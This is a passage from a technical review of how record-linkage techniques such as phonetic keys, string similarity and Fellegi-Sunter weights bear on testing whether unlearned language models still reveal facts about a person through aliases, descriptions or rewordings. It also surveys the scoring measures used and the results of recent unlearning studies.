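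The next step, called blocking, reduces the number of comparisons. In 1959 Howard Newcombe and colleagues linked 34,138 birth records from British Columbia to 114,471 marriage records. There were 3.9 billion possible pairs, and their computer could link only ten records a minute, so, according to Binette and Steorts, the team compared only records whose family names had the same Soundex code.

Soundex is a phonetic key, a short code that similar-sounding names tend to share. It keeps the first letter, drops later vowels along with H, W and Y, and replaces the other consonants with digits. D and T both become 3, for example, so the surnames Ayad and Ayot on a marriage and a birth record both had the code A300. "Vashkirin" and the misspelling "Vashkrin" both become V265. (S and K have the same digit, and Soundex counts them once when only an H separates them.)

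"Waschkirin" becomes W265, so a search restricted to V265 would miss it. Cologne phonetics, a key designed for German, gives V and W the same digit and codes both spellings as 38476. The right key therefore depends on the language in which the name is written.

Later steps can't recover a match that blocking has discarded. Winkler (2005), writing for the US Census Bureau, estimated that if 5% of entries in each field contain typing errors, fast character-by-character searches can miss 20% of true matches, even among people whose name and birth date should identify them uniquely. Dasanaike reduces this risk by running two searches in parallel and scoring the candidates from both. One search takes the 30 candidates closest in meaning, as measured by a language model, and the other takes the 30 that share the most short character sequences. A tester with a single target and a few dozen candidate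 names could skip blocking, but it matters when searching something the size of ParaNames.

### Scoring by spelling

Sakata and colleagues compared names by edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one name into the other. MARTHA and MARHTA are two substitutions apart, or 0.33 when divided by their length of six. The Damerau-Levenshtein variant counts a swap of neighbouring letters as one change, which suits typing errors and halves the distance here.

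Matthew Jaro developed another measure for matching a 1985 test census in Tampa, Florida, to a follow-up survey:

$$J=\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{m}{|s_1|}+\frac{m}{|s_2|}+\frac{m-t}{m}\right).$$

Here $|s_1|$ and $|s_2|$ are the lengths of the strings and $m$ is the number of matching characters. Two characters match if they are the same and at most $\lfloor \max(|s_1|,|s_2|)/2\rfloor-1$ positions apart. The last quantity, $t$, is half the number of matching characters that are out of order. In MARTHA and MARHTA all six letters match, because the T and the H are each one position away and the limit is two. These two letters are out of order, so $t=1$ and

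$$J=\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{6}{6}+\frac{6}{6}+\frac{5}{6}\right)=0.944.$$

William Winkler added a bonus for strings that begin the same way, giving Jaro-Winkler similarity:

$$JW=J+\ell p(1-J).$$

Here $\ell$ is the number of initial characters the strings share, up to a maximum of four, and $p$ is usually 0.1. Both strings start with MAR, so $\ell=3$ and the result is $0.944+3\times0.1\times0.056=0.961$.

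The table applies these measures to Teodora Vashkirin, whose surname has the Soundex code V265. Teodora Vashkilin is another invented person, a dentist.

| Compared with "Teodora Vashkirin" | Edits | Jaro-Winkler | Soundex of surname or nickname |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theodora Vashkrin, the misspelling | 2 | 0.95 | V265 |
| Teodora Vashkilin, the dentist | 1 | 0.98 | V245 |
| Wren, the nickname | 15 | 0.37 | W650 |
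| Теодора Вашкирин, before conversion | 16 | 0.37 | none |

Both string measures rank the dentist above the misspelling. Soundex gets these two right, but it would also give V265 to anyone else called Vashkirin. The nickname looks unrelated by every measure, and the Cyrillic form shares only the space character with the canonical name. In a similar example from Dasanaike with common names, "Robert" has a similarity of 0.97 to "Roberta", who is almost certainly someone else, and 0.50 to "Bob".

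Chen and Zhang tested how well spelling alone can match names across scripts. They collected names of people from the Mongol world, recorded in different languages, scripts and spelling traditions, and formed 316 test pairs. In half of the pairs, both names referred to the same person. Exact matching classified 48.4% of pairs correctly, about what guessing would achieve. Edit distance reached 53.2%, and converting all names to Latin characters first raised this to 59.8%. A multilingual embedding model, which turns each name into a vector, did best at 64.9%. Conversion helped but wasn't enough, although historical names are an unusually hard case.

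Names can also be matched across scripts by sound. *Symphonym* (2026) describes a neural network that maps place names from 36 writing systems into one space according to pronunciation. The network does much better than simple string measures across scripts, but those measures remain preferable within the Latin script, so edit distance is probably still the better tool for a misspelling like "Theodora Vashkrin".

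### Combining names with facts

A name gives stronger evidence together with other information. Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter set out the standard theory in 1969. For each field, such as surname or birth year, let $m$ be the probability that two records agree on it if they belong to the same person, and $u$ the probability that they agree if they belong to different people. (This $m$ has nothing to do with Jaro's.) If errors and coincidences in one field are independent of those in the others, the evidence from agreeing fields adds up:

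$$W=\sum_i \log_2\frac{m_i}{u_i}.$$

A field that disagrees contributes $\log_2\frac{1-m_i}{1-u_i}$ instead, which is normally negative.

Suppose a candidate record agrees with Teodora's on surname and birth year. For surnames, take $m=0.9$, because one true match in ten has a spelling error, and $u=0.001$. For birth years, take $m=0.95$ and $u=0.02$. The weights are

$$\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.001}=9.8 \quad\text{and}\quad \log_2\frac{0.95}{0.02}=5.6,$$

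which sum to 15.4. Agreement on both fields is then about 43,000 times as likely for the same person as for two different people.

Even with a weight this high, the two records may not match, because true matches are rare among all possible pairs. Binette and Steorts show how to turn the weight into a probability with Bayes' rule. If one pair in 10,000 is a true match, the probability of a match is 81% when the surname and birth year both agree, or 8% when only the surname is compared and it agrees. If the surname agrees and the birth year doesn't, the total weight falls to 5.5 and the probability to about 0.5%.

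The weight can also depend on which value the records share. Binette and Steorts point out that two records that share the name "Xander" are more likely to match than two that share "John", and a rare surname like Vashkirin would count for more than Smith. But the independence assumption often fails. Teodora's sister would share her surname, her birthplace and her mother's occupation, so adding up those agreements would overstate the evidence that the two are one person.

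Nicknames are easier to match when other fields are available. In Dasanaike's simulation, Fellegi-Sunter software handled nicknames in voter records about as well as his method based on language models, presumably because the surname and birth year still matched. A question about Wren usually gives neither, so the software may not be able to connect "Wren" to Teodora in a tester's list of names.

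Matching a description to a person depends entirely on facts. To link "the clockmaker who rebuilt the tide clock at Port Sellick" to Teodora, someone must know that she rebuilt it and that no other clockmaker did. Facts can also separate people whose names are identical. Chen and Zhang tested five language models on five pairs of different people, where both people in each pair had exactly the same name. From the names alone, the models got none of the 25 answers right, counting refusals to decide as failures. With facts from historical sources, such as dates, offices and relatives, they got 24 right and declined to decide on the other one.

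Adding names sometimes caused errors. On a larger set of 108 pairs, the small open model Qwen3-8B was correct 94% of the time when given only the facts and 88% when given the names too, although this difference could be due to chance. The names led it to merge ten pairs of people it had told apart without them. Chen and Zhang included only pairs with independent sources for both sides, so matching people with sparser records would probably be harder.

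Language models have made it easier to use this kind of evidence. *Entity Matching using Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the best of them, given few or no examples, did as well as older models trained on thousands. Language models can also match terms that are not spelled alike. Dasanaike, for example, had to link "MINISTER" in the 1940 US census to the occupational category "Clergymen", and his method did far better on such entries than Fellegi-Sunter software.

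In *Beyond Scale and Generation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 1,215 matchers of different sizes and designs. Models that read both records together consistently did better than models that encoded each one separately. Larger models sometimes relied more on shortcuts in their training data and made more false matches. The nine datasets cover things such as products, books and films, so the results may not carry over to people. In any case, a language model can connect Wren to Teodora only if it has learned the connection or the tester supplies it.

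### Thresholds and doubtful cases

Fellegi and Sunter used two thresholds on $W$. Pairs above the upper threshold are links, pairs below the lower one are non-links, and a person reviews the "possible links" between them. They proved that, for any chosen rates of false links and missed links, thresholds on $W$ leave the fewest pairs to review. The proof assumes that the probabilities $m$ and $u$ are known, but they seldom are in practice.

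A model can score pairs of names well and still miss most matches if its threshold is badly placed. Gopal and colleagues asked the model Qwen2.5-7B, in Marathi, whether two names in Devanagari belonged to the same person. On 120 people held back for testing, it accepted only 6% of the true pairs and 1% of the false ones. Adding a single constant to its score, chosen on other people's names, raised these figures to 81% and 5%. The model had ranked the pairs fairly well, but its threshold for answering yes was far too high.

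Some language models decline to decide doubtful cases if they have the option. When Chen and Zhang showed four commercial models only the names, they declined to decide on 64% to 96% of the pairs. When they did decide, they were right at least 96.5% of the time. Qwen3-8B always decided and was right 67% of the time. A tester who used one of the commercial models would get few wrong matches but would have to review many pairs by hand.

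Even human reviewers can't always tell whether two records refer to the same person. Binette and Steorts describe two records of killings in El Salvador's civil war with the same date and municipality. One gives a full name, and the other gives what looks like a garbled version of part of it. The records may refer to one man, or to a father and son. If a tester uses a name this ambiguous, the model's answer can't show whether it has forgotten the target.

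### Missed aliases and namesakes

Two measures describe how good a list of references is. Precision is the share of references on the list that really refer to the target. Recall is the share of all references to the target that the list includes:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{correct references on the list}}{\text{all references on the list}},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\text{correct references on the list}}{\text{all correct references}}.$$

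If people use eight names for Teodora and a tester's list has five names, four of them hers, precision is 80% and recall is 50%. In Newcombe's study, the computer had a recall of about 98.3% and a precision of about 99.3%. A tester can estimate precision by checking every name on the list, but recall is much harder to estimate because nobody has a complete list of what people call Teodora.

A missed alias makes unlearning look safer than it is. Suppose a model fails every question about Teodora under her full name, a misspelling and the Cyrillic form, but answers the same questions correctly when asked about "Wren", another name for her. A tester whose list lacks "Wren" would wrongly report that the model had completely forgotten Teodora, because it failed under every name tested.

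Namesakes cause the opposite error, and they are common. Winkler estimated that "John Smith" may occur more than 30,000 times in a national file, or about 1.5 times for each date of birth. Binette and Steorts cite a study of the medical database MEDLINE that found 15,980 articles by a "J. Lee". More than two thirds of all authors shared a name with at least one other.

Suppose there is also a singer called Teodora Vashkirin, and a tester merges her record with the clockmaker's. The test will then include questions about the singer's albums. A model that has forgotten the clockmaker should still answer these correctly, but the tester will count each correct answer as a failure to forget, so unlearning will look worse than it is. The same error occurs if the tester searches the model's output for the target's name and finds a mention of the singer.

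A namesake can also lead the tester to count a correct answer as forgetting. If the tester mistakes the singer's stage name for one of the clockmaker's aliases and uses it to ask what her mother did for a living, the model may correctly describe the singer's mother, which doesn't match the expected answer, the ferry pilot. The tester could remove most of these cases by keeping only questions that the original model answered as expected, since that model would also have described the singer's mother.

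The better threshold depends on which error is worse. Benjamin Tepping proposed in 1968 to assign a loss to each kind of error and choose the action with the lowest expected loss. If a missed alias could expose private information, a low threshold makes sense, with manual review to remove the namesakes it lets in. A high threshold is better for comparing two unlearning methods, because doubtful names would add noise to both methods' scores.

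### How published tests chose their references

ShadowBench, the benchmark of descriptions, prioritises precision. Maharjan and Liu used software to select sentences rich in organisations, dates, products and works, and to discard passing events such as controversies. They then checked manually that each description fitted only one person. In a test on ten people with 2,697 sentences between them, the automatic filters removed a third of the sentences, and only about 2% remained after the manual audit.

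The check makes it unlikely that a correct answer is really about someone else. It also means ShadowBench tests unusually clear descriptions, while actual users may write vaguer ones that a model can still resolve. The anonymised questions don't test nicknames or other spellings.

*Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of references. It introduces an unlearning method, ERUF, and tests it on 11 famous people, including Taylor Swift and Barack Obama. Its appendix describes several kinds of probe that omit the canonical name. Alias probes use nicknames, stage names or shortened forms such as "T. Swift". Other probes give a description, a quiz-style clue or a masked name with some context.

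The appendix explains why each kind of probe is useful but does not say where the aliases came from, so it is hard to judge which ones are missing. By contrast, Mahmood and colleagues say they used facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata to build the questions from which ERUF learns to recognise a person. The example "T. Swift" keeps the surname, so it tests less than a nickname like "Wren" would.

Their descriptions vary in how precisely they identify someone. A "Detroit rapper associated with Slim Shady" can only be Eminem, but "a South Asian vocalist associated with romantic songs in Bollywood cinema" fits many singers. If a model responds to the second description with another singer's name, it may have forgotten the target or given an equally good answer. Comparing the results with the original model's helps, because the ambiguity affects both models, but the comparison doesn't show which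 singer the question was about.

Mahmood and colleagues also use the alias list when they examine the answers, because they treat a known alias in the output as one sign of recovery. If the list lacked a nickname, an answer that used only that nickname would not meet this criterion.

Neither Maharjan and Liu nor Mahmood and colleagues report scoring candidate names by spelling, using a phonetic key or calculating a Fellegi-Sunter weight. They also don't estimate recall, so their results apply to the references they tried, and we don't know what share of each person's other names those references cover.

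## How survival is measured

After choosing the names and asking the questions, a tester has to score the answers. Suppose the forget set's answer to the question about Teodora Vashkirin's mother is "She piloted a ferry." An unlearned model might write that sentence, give the same fact in other words, name another job, decline to answer or produce nonsense. The common measures score these responses very differently, and some score a wrong answer higher than a right one.

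### Word overlap

RWKU, the benchmark of famous people, scores answers by ROUGE-L recall. This takes the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both texts (not necessarily side by side) and divides its length by the length of the reference answer:

$$\text{ROUGE-L recall}=\frac{\mathrm{LCS}(\text{reference},\text{answer})}{|\text{reference}|}.$$

A score of 1 means that the answer contains every word of the reference in order. If the reference is "She piloted a ferry", the wrong answer "She piloted a plane" scores 0.75 because it shares three of the four words, while the correct answer "Ferry pilot" scores only 0.25.

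Overlap can also be low before any unlearning. Maharjan and Liu's copy of Qwen3 8B scored only 0.31 on direct questions about Elon Musk at the start and 0.27 after gradient ascent, a drop so small that it is hard to interpret.

Extraction strength is stricter. The tester gives the model the question plus the first few tokens of the reference answer, and finds the smallest number of tokens, $k^*$, after which the model completes the rest exactly. For an answer of $T$ tokens,

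$$\mathrm{ES}=1-\frac{k^*}{T}.$$

Suppose the correct answer is "She piloted a ferry" and each word is one token. A model that writes this from the question alone scores 1, and one that needs to be given "She piloted" first scores 0.5. A model that writes "She piloted a boat", and still ends with "boat" after the tester supplies "She piloted a", scores 0, even though its answer gives a reader most of the fact.

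*Learning What to Forget* (Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion, 2026) treats extraction strength as a lower bound on what a model has memorized. It compares unlearning methods on TOFU by the gap in extraction strength between the retain and forget sets. Two methods had nearly equal gaps, 0.712 and 0.717, but scored 35 and 78 out of 100 for net forgetting when a language model judged their answers.

### Answer likelihood

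A tester can also skip the written answer and measure how probable the model finds the right one. The tester feeds in the correct answer one token at a time and records the probability of each next correct token, whatever the model would have written itself. The usual score is the geometric mean of these probabilities:

$$p=\Big(\prod_{t=1}^{|y|}\pi_\theta(y_t\,|\,x,y_{<t})\Big)^{1/|y|}.$$

Some papers report perplexity, which is $1/p$ for a word the model gives probability $p$. Likelihood can reveal partial forgetting before the answer changes, but even a large fall in likelihood may leave the answer the same. If the probability of "ferry" drops from 0.95 to 0.40 and the next most probable word has 0.20, a model that always picks the most probable word still writes "ferry".

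Easily predicted words can keep the score high even when the important word is unlikely. If the model gives "She", "piloted" and "a" a probability of 0.99 each and "ferry" only 0.10, the score is still 0.56. The measure also covers only one wording, so unlearning may lower the probability of "She piloted a ferry" but leave "Her mother was a ferry pilot" as likely as before.

### Multiple-choice accuracy

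WMDP and ShadowBench use multiple-choice questions, which are easy to mark. If a model retains the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and picks at random on the rest, its expected accuracy with four options is $k+(1-k)/4$. An accuracy of 40% therefore corresponds to retaining only 20% of the answers. An accuracy well below 25% isn't evidence of complete forgetting, because a model can consistently avoid the right option only if it can distinguish it from the others.

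Multiple-choice questions give the model help that a real user's question wouldn't, since it only has to recognise the right answer or rule out the others. But the format can also make forgetting look better than it is. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) studied twelve methods, mainly on WMDP, and concluded that multiple-choice accuracy often overstates forgetting because it doesn't measure the model's free-form answers. The study found that the format also hides damage, because a model may still choose well among options after losing much of its ability to write useful answers. It recommends adding open questions.

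### A language model as judge

Marking answers to open questions requires recognising the same fact in different words, and most recent studies use another language model to do this. The marking model receives the question, the reference answer, the unlearned model's answer and marking instructions.

*Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) studies 174 combinations of language and script. Its judge splits each reference answer into separate facts and decides whether the model's answer discloses none, part or all of each fact. "Full leakage" is the share of answers that disclose every fact completely, and "any disclosure" is the share that disclose at least part of one.

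For descriptions, the marker should also ignore facts that the question has already given away. *Does Unlearning Survive Collaboration?* (2026) does this with a coverage score,

$$C=\frac{100}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{|\mathcal{F}_i|}\sum_{f\in\mathcal{F}_i}c_{if},$$

where $\mathcal{F}_i$ is the list of facts that question $i$ doesn't supply, and $c_{if}$ is 1 if the answer contains fact $f$ and 0 otherwise. If a question describes Teodora as the clockmaker who rebuilt the tide clock at Port Sellick, an answer that repeats this earns nothing.

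Judges make mistakes. Skow and colleagues compared their judge with a human rater on 192 facts from TOFU, and the two gave the same status (none, part or all) to 81.8% of the facts. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which two model judges disagreed, so agreement on ordinary answers may be higher.

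The direction of the errors matters more for unlearning. The judge's rate of any disclosure was 11.4 percentage points lower than the human's. Its rate of full leakage was 4.1 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Partial leaks are therefore probably more common than this judge's figures suggest.

Simpler verdicts are more reliable. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026), which tests deletion from an AI agent's stored memory instead of its weights, a judge and a human agreed on 98 of 100 right-or-wrong decisions. Humans also disagree with each other at times. In *Does Unlearning Survive Collaboration?*, the two annotators, who had help from a language model, agreed on 93% of 4,000 yes-or-no decisions.

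Some studies compare judges only with other models. *GRACE* (2026) reports strong agreement among three model judges on five of six criteria and much weaker agreement on the sixth. Such agreement is only limited evidence of accuracy, because models can share the same errors.

A judge whose average scores look accurate can still mislead when little leakage remains. *MLUBench* (2026) compared GPT-4o's scores with those of two doctoral students on ten groups of tasks for a model that handles images and text. The scores never differed by more than 0.07, but in one group GPT-4o's score was 0.07 and the students' was 0.01.

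### Residual access

None of these scores, taken alone, separates what survived unlearning from what the model could have guessed anyway. Skow and colleagues correct for this with residual access:

$$R=\frac{p_U-p_O}{p_{FT}-p_O}.$$

Here $p_U$ is the average likelihood of the right answers in the unlearned model, $p_O$ in the reference model (the "oracle") and $p_{FT}$ in the original model, which was fine-tuned on the facts. ($R$ here is a number, not the retain set.) If $R=0$, the unlearned model does no better than one that never saw the forget set. If $R=1$, it does as well as the original model.

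The tester must calculate all three likelihoods with the same form of the question. The following figures are invented.

| Name in the question | Original, $p_{FT}$ | Reference, $p_O$ | Unlearned, $p_U$ | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teodora Vashkirin | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.025 |
| Wren | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.60 |

Training added 0.80 under the full name but only 0.40 under the nickname "Wren". Unlearning removed nearly all of the gain under the full name, but under "Wren" $0.34-0.10=0.24$ is left, which is 60% of the gain. A tester who compared 0.34 with the original 0.90 for the full name would wrongly conclude that unlearning had removed most of the knowledge accessible through "Wren".

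$R$ becomes unstable if the original model barely knew the facts under that name. With $p_{FT}=0.12$ and $p_O=0.10$, a change of 0.01 in $p_U$ moves $R$ by 0.5. Because $R$ is computed from averages over many facts, it can be only 0.1 even when one fact in ten survives intact.

$R$ can also be negative, when unlearning pushes the right answers below the level of the reference model. Averaging across names can then hide a high value, since an $R$ of −0.4 under one name and 0.6 under another average to 0.1. Skow and colleagues saw something similar with gradient difference, which removed 110.5% of the access on average when both question and answer were in a new language, while the worst language typically kept 26%.

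The formula needs a reference model, so a tester can calculate $R$ on TOFU but not on RWKU.

### Controls for a fair alias test

A tester needs a cut-off to decide which aliases worked before unlearning. When Skow and colleagues rank languages by residual access, they require $p_{FT}\ge0.10$ and a gap $p_{FT}-p_O$ of at least 0.05. The same rule would work for nicknames, and "Wren" passes it easily in the invented example.

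Maharjan and Liu use a "gold subset" containing only the questions that the original model answered correctly after explicitly identifying the person. The original model therefore scores 100% on this subset, which makes losses easy to read. It also slightly exaggerates them, because some of those correct answers were probably lucky, and a second run of the same model might miss a few without any unlearning.

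Methods also need comparing at equal forgetting under the canonical name. Otherwise a method may leave less access through "Wren" simply because someone trained it for longer. Skow and colleagues save the model at short intervals during unlearning and calculate, for each language $\ell$ in the forget set,

$$\text{Progress}_{t,\ell}=\frac{p_{FT,\ell}-p_{t,\ell}}{p_{FT,\ell}-p_{O,\ell}},$$

where $p_{t,\ell}$ is the likelihood at save $t$. They leave out of the comparison everything after the first save at which progress averages at least 0.95 and no language is below 0.90. Only then do they measure residual access in the other languages.

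An alias test would use the canonical name in place of the languages in the forget set. For Teodora, the tester would stop at the first saved checkpoint where the likelihood under her full name is 0.14 or less, then calculate $R$ for the alias "Wren". The match is approximate because a method can overshoot the threshold between checkpoints. At the stopping point in the 174-language study, SimNPO had removed an average of 97.2% of access in the training language, and RMU 100.2%.

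Maharjan and Liu instead evaluated each method at its strongest forgetting that kept perplexity on ordinary text below 100. In Qwen3 8B, word overlap on direct questions ended at 0.27 for gradient ascent and 0.11 for NPO, so differences between the methods on descriptions may partly reflect how much forgetting each had produced. Tuning also affects results. When Yüce and colleagues tuned every method properly, RMU did much better on TOFU than earlier papers had reported.

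The last control checks that the model still writes sensible text, since a model that produces gibberish leaks nothing under any name. Perplexity on ordinary text is a common measure, but the limit set for it can be too loose. After NPO, Llama-3 8B's perplexity rose from 4.7 to 82.3 and its accuracy on related people fell from 100% to 36.5%. That perplexity still met Maharjan and Liu's limit.

It is better to look at what the model writes. Skow and colleagues' judge flags unreadable answers and answers in the wrong language, separately from leakage. Yüce and colleagues measure how often short word sequences repeat, and have a judge compare the unlearned model's answers to ordinary requests with the original's. Their win rate is

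$$\mathrm{WR}=100\cdot\frac{\text{wins}+0.5\,\text{ties}}{\text{wins}+\text{losses}+\text{ties}},$$

so 50 means that quality has not changed. On TOFU, the method with the most forgetting in their main comparison had a win rate of just 11.

### The worst of many rewordings

Someone looking for a fact can ask more than once. *Unlearning That Lasts* therefore scores each fact by the most successful of several paraphrases, and Yüce and colleagues do the same. If $q^{(1)},\dots,q^{(N)}$ are rewordings of one question, $\hat a^{(i)}$ is the model's answer to the $i$-th, and $J$ is the judge's score from 0 to 1 against the reference answer $a$, then

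$$J_{\text{worst}}=\max_i J(q^{(i)},a,\hat a^{(i)}),\qquad J_{\text{avg}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i J(q^{(i)},a,\hat a^{(i)}).$$

A fact counts as forgotten only if no version of the question recovers it. Yüce and colleagues also put a few random question-answer pairs from the retain set before each rewording, and take the highest score with or without those pairs. For knowledge the model should keep, they use the average score, because failing on one awkward rewording shouldn't count as lost knowledge.

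The average and worst-case scores can be far apart. If one rewording in ten recovers each fact, the average is 10% and the worst-case score is 100%. The average estimates how often a casual user would get the fact, while the worst case shows whether a persistent user could. The same calculation works for aliases if each version uses a different name.

Worst-case scores tend to rise as the tester adds rewordings. If each rewording has an independent 10% chance of recovering a fact, five rewordings would recover about 41% of facts and ten would recover about 65%. Worst-case scores from studies that use different numbers of rewordings are therefore not directly comparable.

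Lucky guesses and judging errors also add up over repeated tries. A judge that wrongly reports recovery in 2% of answers would wrongly flag about 18% of facts as recovered after ten tries at each. Where a reference model exists, the tester should put it through the same rewordings, because its worst-case score won't be zero either.

### Persistence that the answer may not show

Some models write out their reasoning before giving a final answer, and forgotten knowledge can appear there. *REDaCT* (2026) accordingly defines unlearning for these models as removing the forget set's influence from both. Maharjan and Liu measure this with the latent entity leakage rate, or LELR. For $N$ questions that describe the target without naming it, and a set $T$ of identifying names,

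$$\mathrm{LELR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{reasoning trace } i \text{ contains a name in } T\big].$$

A high value shows that the model can still infer the name from the description. Qwen3 8B's lower accuracy when told not to mention the name suggests that mentioning it also helps the model answer. However, the instruction itself may have distracted the model, and Maharjan and Liu report no control that forbids a different word.

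A low LELR is weak evidence of forgetting, because the model may use a nickname that isn't in $T$ or answer without naming anyone, and a broken model also scores zero. Maharjan and Liu found high accuracy alongside an LELR of zero for some obscure people.

LELR can't distinguish a passing mention from a full disclosure, and it doesn't suit a technical field, which has no single name to search for. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) instead sorts traces into four categories by how much sensitive information they contain. After RMU, 19.7% of traces on WMDP were in the three categories that involve leakage.

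Mahmood and colleagues look for traces of the target in the model's probabilities. They choose a set $V$ of up to ten single-token keywords about the person, filling any gaps with pieces of the name, and add up the probability of these tokens over the first ten steps of an answer. EL10 compares the total after and before unlearning:

$$\mathrm{EL10}=\frac{M_{\text{after}}}{M_{\text{before}}},\qquad M=\sum_{t=1}^{10}\sum_{v\in V}\pi(v\,|\,x,y_{<t}).$$

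They interpret EL10 alongside the subject mention rate, the share of answers that contain the target's name. If the name appears in at most 5% of answers, they call the result attenuation when EL10 is below 1 and obfuscation when it is above 1. In obfuscation, the model avoids the name but gives the associated words more probability than before. They call a mention rate above 5% instability.

The mention rate is a poor measure of leaked facts because it counts "I can't discuss Teodora Vashkirin" but not "She piloted a ferry." EL10 partly compensates for this, but it is still calculated from output probabilities, and Mahmood and colleagues describe it as a proxy that doesn't prove deletion. A model that starts every answer with the same ten-token refusal could have a very low EL10 and still hold all the facts.

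The ratio also doesn't show how small the probabilities are. In one run, an EL10 of 10.4 corresponded to a probability mass of 0.00013. Before unlearning, the mass was about 60,000 times larger for Gordon Ramsay than for Kanye West, so the result may depend heavily on the chosen keywords. For Teodora, the keyword set might include fragments such as "ash" and "kir", which also occur in unrelated words.

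For questions that avoid the canonical name, Mahmood and colleagues count an answer as recovery if it contains a known name for the target, if it includes at least 15% of the keywords, or if the probability mass on target words reaches 0.02 over eight steps. The rule is deliberately permissive. With ReGLU, one of the methods they tested, fewer than 10% of answers named the target, but the recovery rate was 72%. Most of those recoveries must have come from keywords or probabilities, which don't show that a user would have learned a correct fact.

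## People asked about by alias or description

Two studies from 2026 test unlearned models with questions that refer to people without using their canonical names. Mahmood and colleagues report separate results for nicknames, descriptions and other clues, while Maharjan and Liu use only descriptions. In both studies, unlearned models often still produced information about the person. But some of these models also did so when the question used the name, so in those cases the alias or description made no difference. The RWKU benchmark has included aliases since 2024, but mostly reports their results together with those for other kinds of question.

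### Synonyms and hints in RWKU

*Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2026) gives an example of RWKU's synonym probes that asks for the pen name of the mastermind behind *The Stand*. The question describes Stephen King without naming him, and the answer is Richard Bachman. The paper's example of a background hint starts with King's full name and a remark about his writing, so it tests whether extra context brings the answer back, which has little to do with aliases.

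Jin and colleagues published the first results in 2024. In LLaMA3 8B, gradient ascent lowered the word-overlap score on plain questions about the target from 0.76 to 0.32, but lowered the combined score on the nine harder kinds of probe only from 0.78 to 0.47. NPO left a smaller gap, with final scores of 0.21 on plain questions and 0.25 on the harder probes. Refusal training ended at 0.13 and 0.23. These runs updated all the model's weights. Runs that trained only a small add-on removed much less.

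Aliases probably don't explain most of the gap. Jin and colleagues single out four kinds of probe as effective: commands before the question, affirmative phrases after it, multiple choice and reverse queries. They don't include synonyms or background hints. The success of reverse queries shows that some unlearned models could still produce a name when given a description.

The newer runs use Phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters. Zaradoukas and colleagues test PURGE, which rewards the model for answers that contain none of 50 terms associated with the person. PURGE lowered the score on the harder probes from 0.60 to 0.48, improving on eight of the nine kinds. NPO did better, at 0.37. The harder probes again scored higher than plain questions, by 0.11 after NPO and 0.06 after PURGE, but the difference was already 0.08 before any unlearning, so in this model the harder probes recovered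 little that plain questions didn't.

Zaradoukas, Gabrielli and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ran PURGE again on 20 people. The score on the harder probes fell from 0.63 to 0.41, almost twice the drop in the first study. A version that penalises the most important terms more heavily reached 0.39. If two runs of the same method can differ this much, small differences between methods on RWKU don't mean much.

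*CAP* (2026) also uses RWKU's harder probes, including synonyms, and reports that changes in the input can defeat methods that update a model's weights. It proposes adding a tailored instruction to each question instead. But it averages its results over several kinds of probe, so they don't show how much the aliases contribute.

### Results by kind of clue

Mahmood and colleagues tested Llama-3.1 8B before unlearning and after unlearning with each of five methods. The targets were ten singers and rappers and the band Queen. They compared their own method, ERUF, with four existing ones, SimNPO, OPT-OUT, LUNAR and ReGLU. OPT-OUT is designed to remove information about a person while keeping information about related people. LUNAR redirects the model's internal activations, and ReGLU uses the model's representations to guide a small update to its weights. ERUF weakens a pattern of internal activity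 associated with the person.

The table gives the percentage of answers that Mahmood and colleagues counted as recovery.

| Question refers to the target by | Original | OPT-OUT | SimNPO | ReGLU | LUNAR | ERUF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical name | 77.1 | 72.7 | 84.8 | 54.5 | 78.8 | 12.9 |
| Alias only | 88.9 | 73.9 | 87.9 | 93.9 | 69.7 | 22.5 |
| Description only | 69.7 | 52.5 | 85.9 | 81.8 | 71.2 | 21.3 |
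| Relation clue | 79.0 | 55.1 | 90.9 | 72.7 | 68.7 | 15.5 |
| Masked name | 40.0 | 45.5 | 38.2 | 63.6 | 49.1 | 21.7 |

Relation clues are quiz-style hints, such as a song or a collaborator, and masked-name questions hide all or part of the name.

The alias row can mislead on its own because it makes four of the five methods appear to fail as soon as someone uses a nickname. After SimNPO, for example, the recovery rate under aliases was 87.9%, almost the same as in the original model, but it was also 84.8% when the question used the canonical name. SimNPO had not made this model forget the targets, so its result under aliases can't show that forgetting failed to carry over.

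The same is true of OPT-OUT and LUNAR, which had recovery rates of 72.7% and 78.8% under the canonical name. Another measurement supports this reading. On ordinary questions about the targets, 73% of answers still contained the target's name after SimNPO, 56% after LUNAR and 50% after OPT-OUT.

ReGLU, the exception, reduced recovery under the canonical name from 77.1% to 54.5%, but recovery under aliases was still 93.9%. This would be expected if unlearning had mainly changed the link between the canonical name and the knowledge, and left other links to that knowledge intact.

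The 39-point gap between ReGLU's two figures is too large to be noise, though it comes from only eleven targets. The rise from 88.9% to 93.9% under aliases is probably not meaningful. The percentages imply that the original model and the comparison methods answered different numbers of questions. For direct questions, the percentages are consistent with 70 questions for the original model and 66 for the comparison methods.

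### What counts as recovery

Under Mahmood and colleagues' permissive rule, associated keywords or probabilities can be enough for a response to count toward these rates, even without the name. The rates don't measure factual accuracy. For example, one alias question asks for music-trivia clues about "T. Swift", which has no single right answer.

They also report the alias-hit rate, the share of answers that contain a known name for the target. It is always lower than the recovery rate because it excludes keywords and probabilities. For ReGLU under aliases, the alias-hit rate was 37.0% and the recovery rate was 93.9%, so at least 56.9 points of the recovery rate came from answers that didn't name the person.

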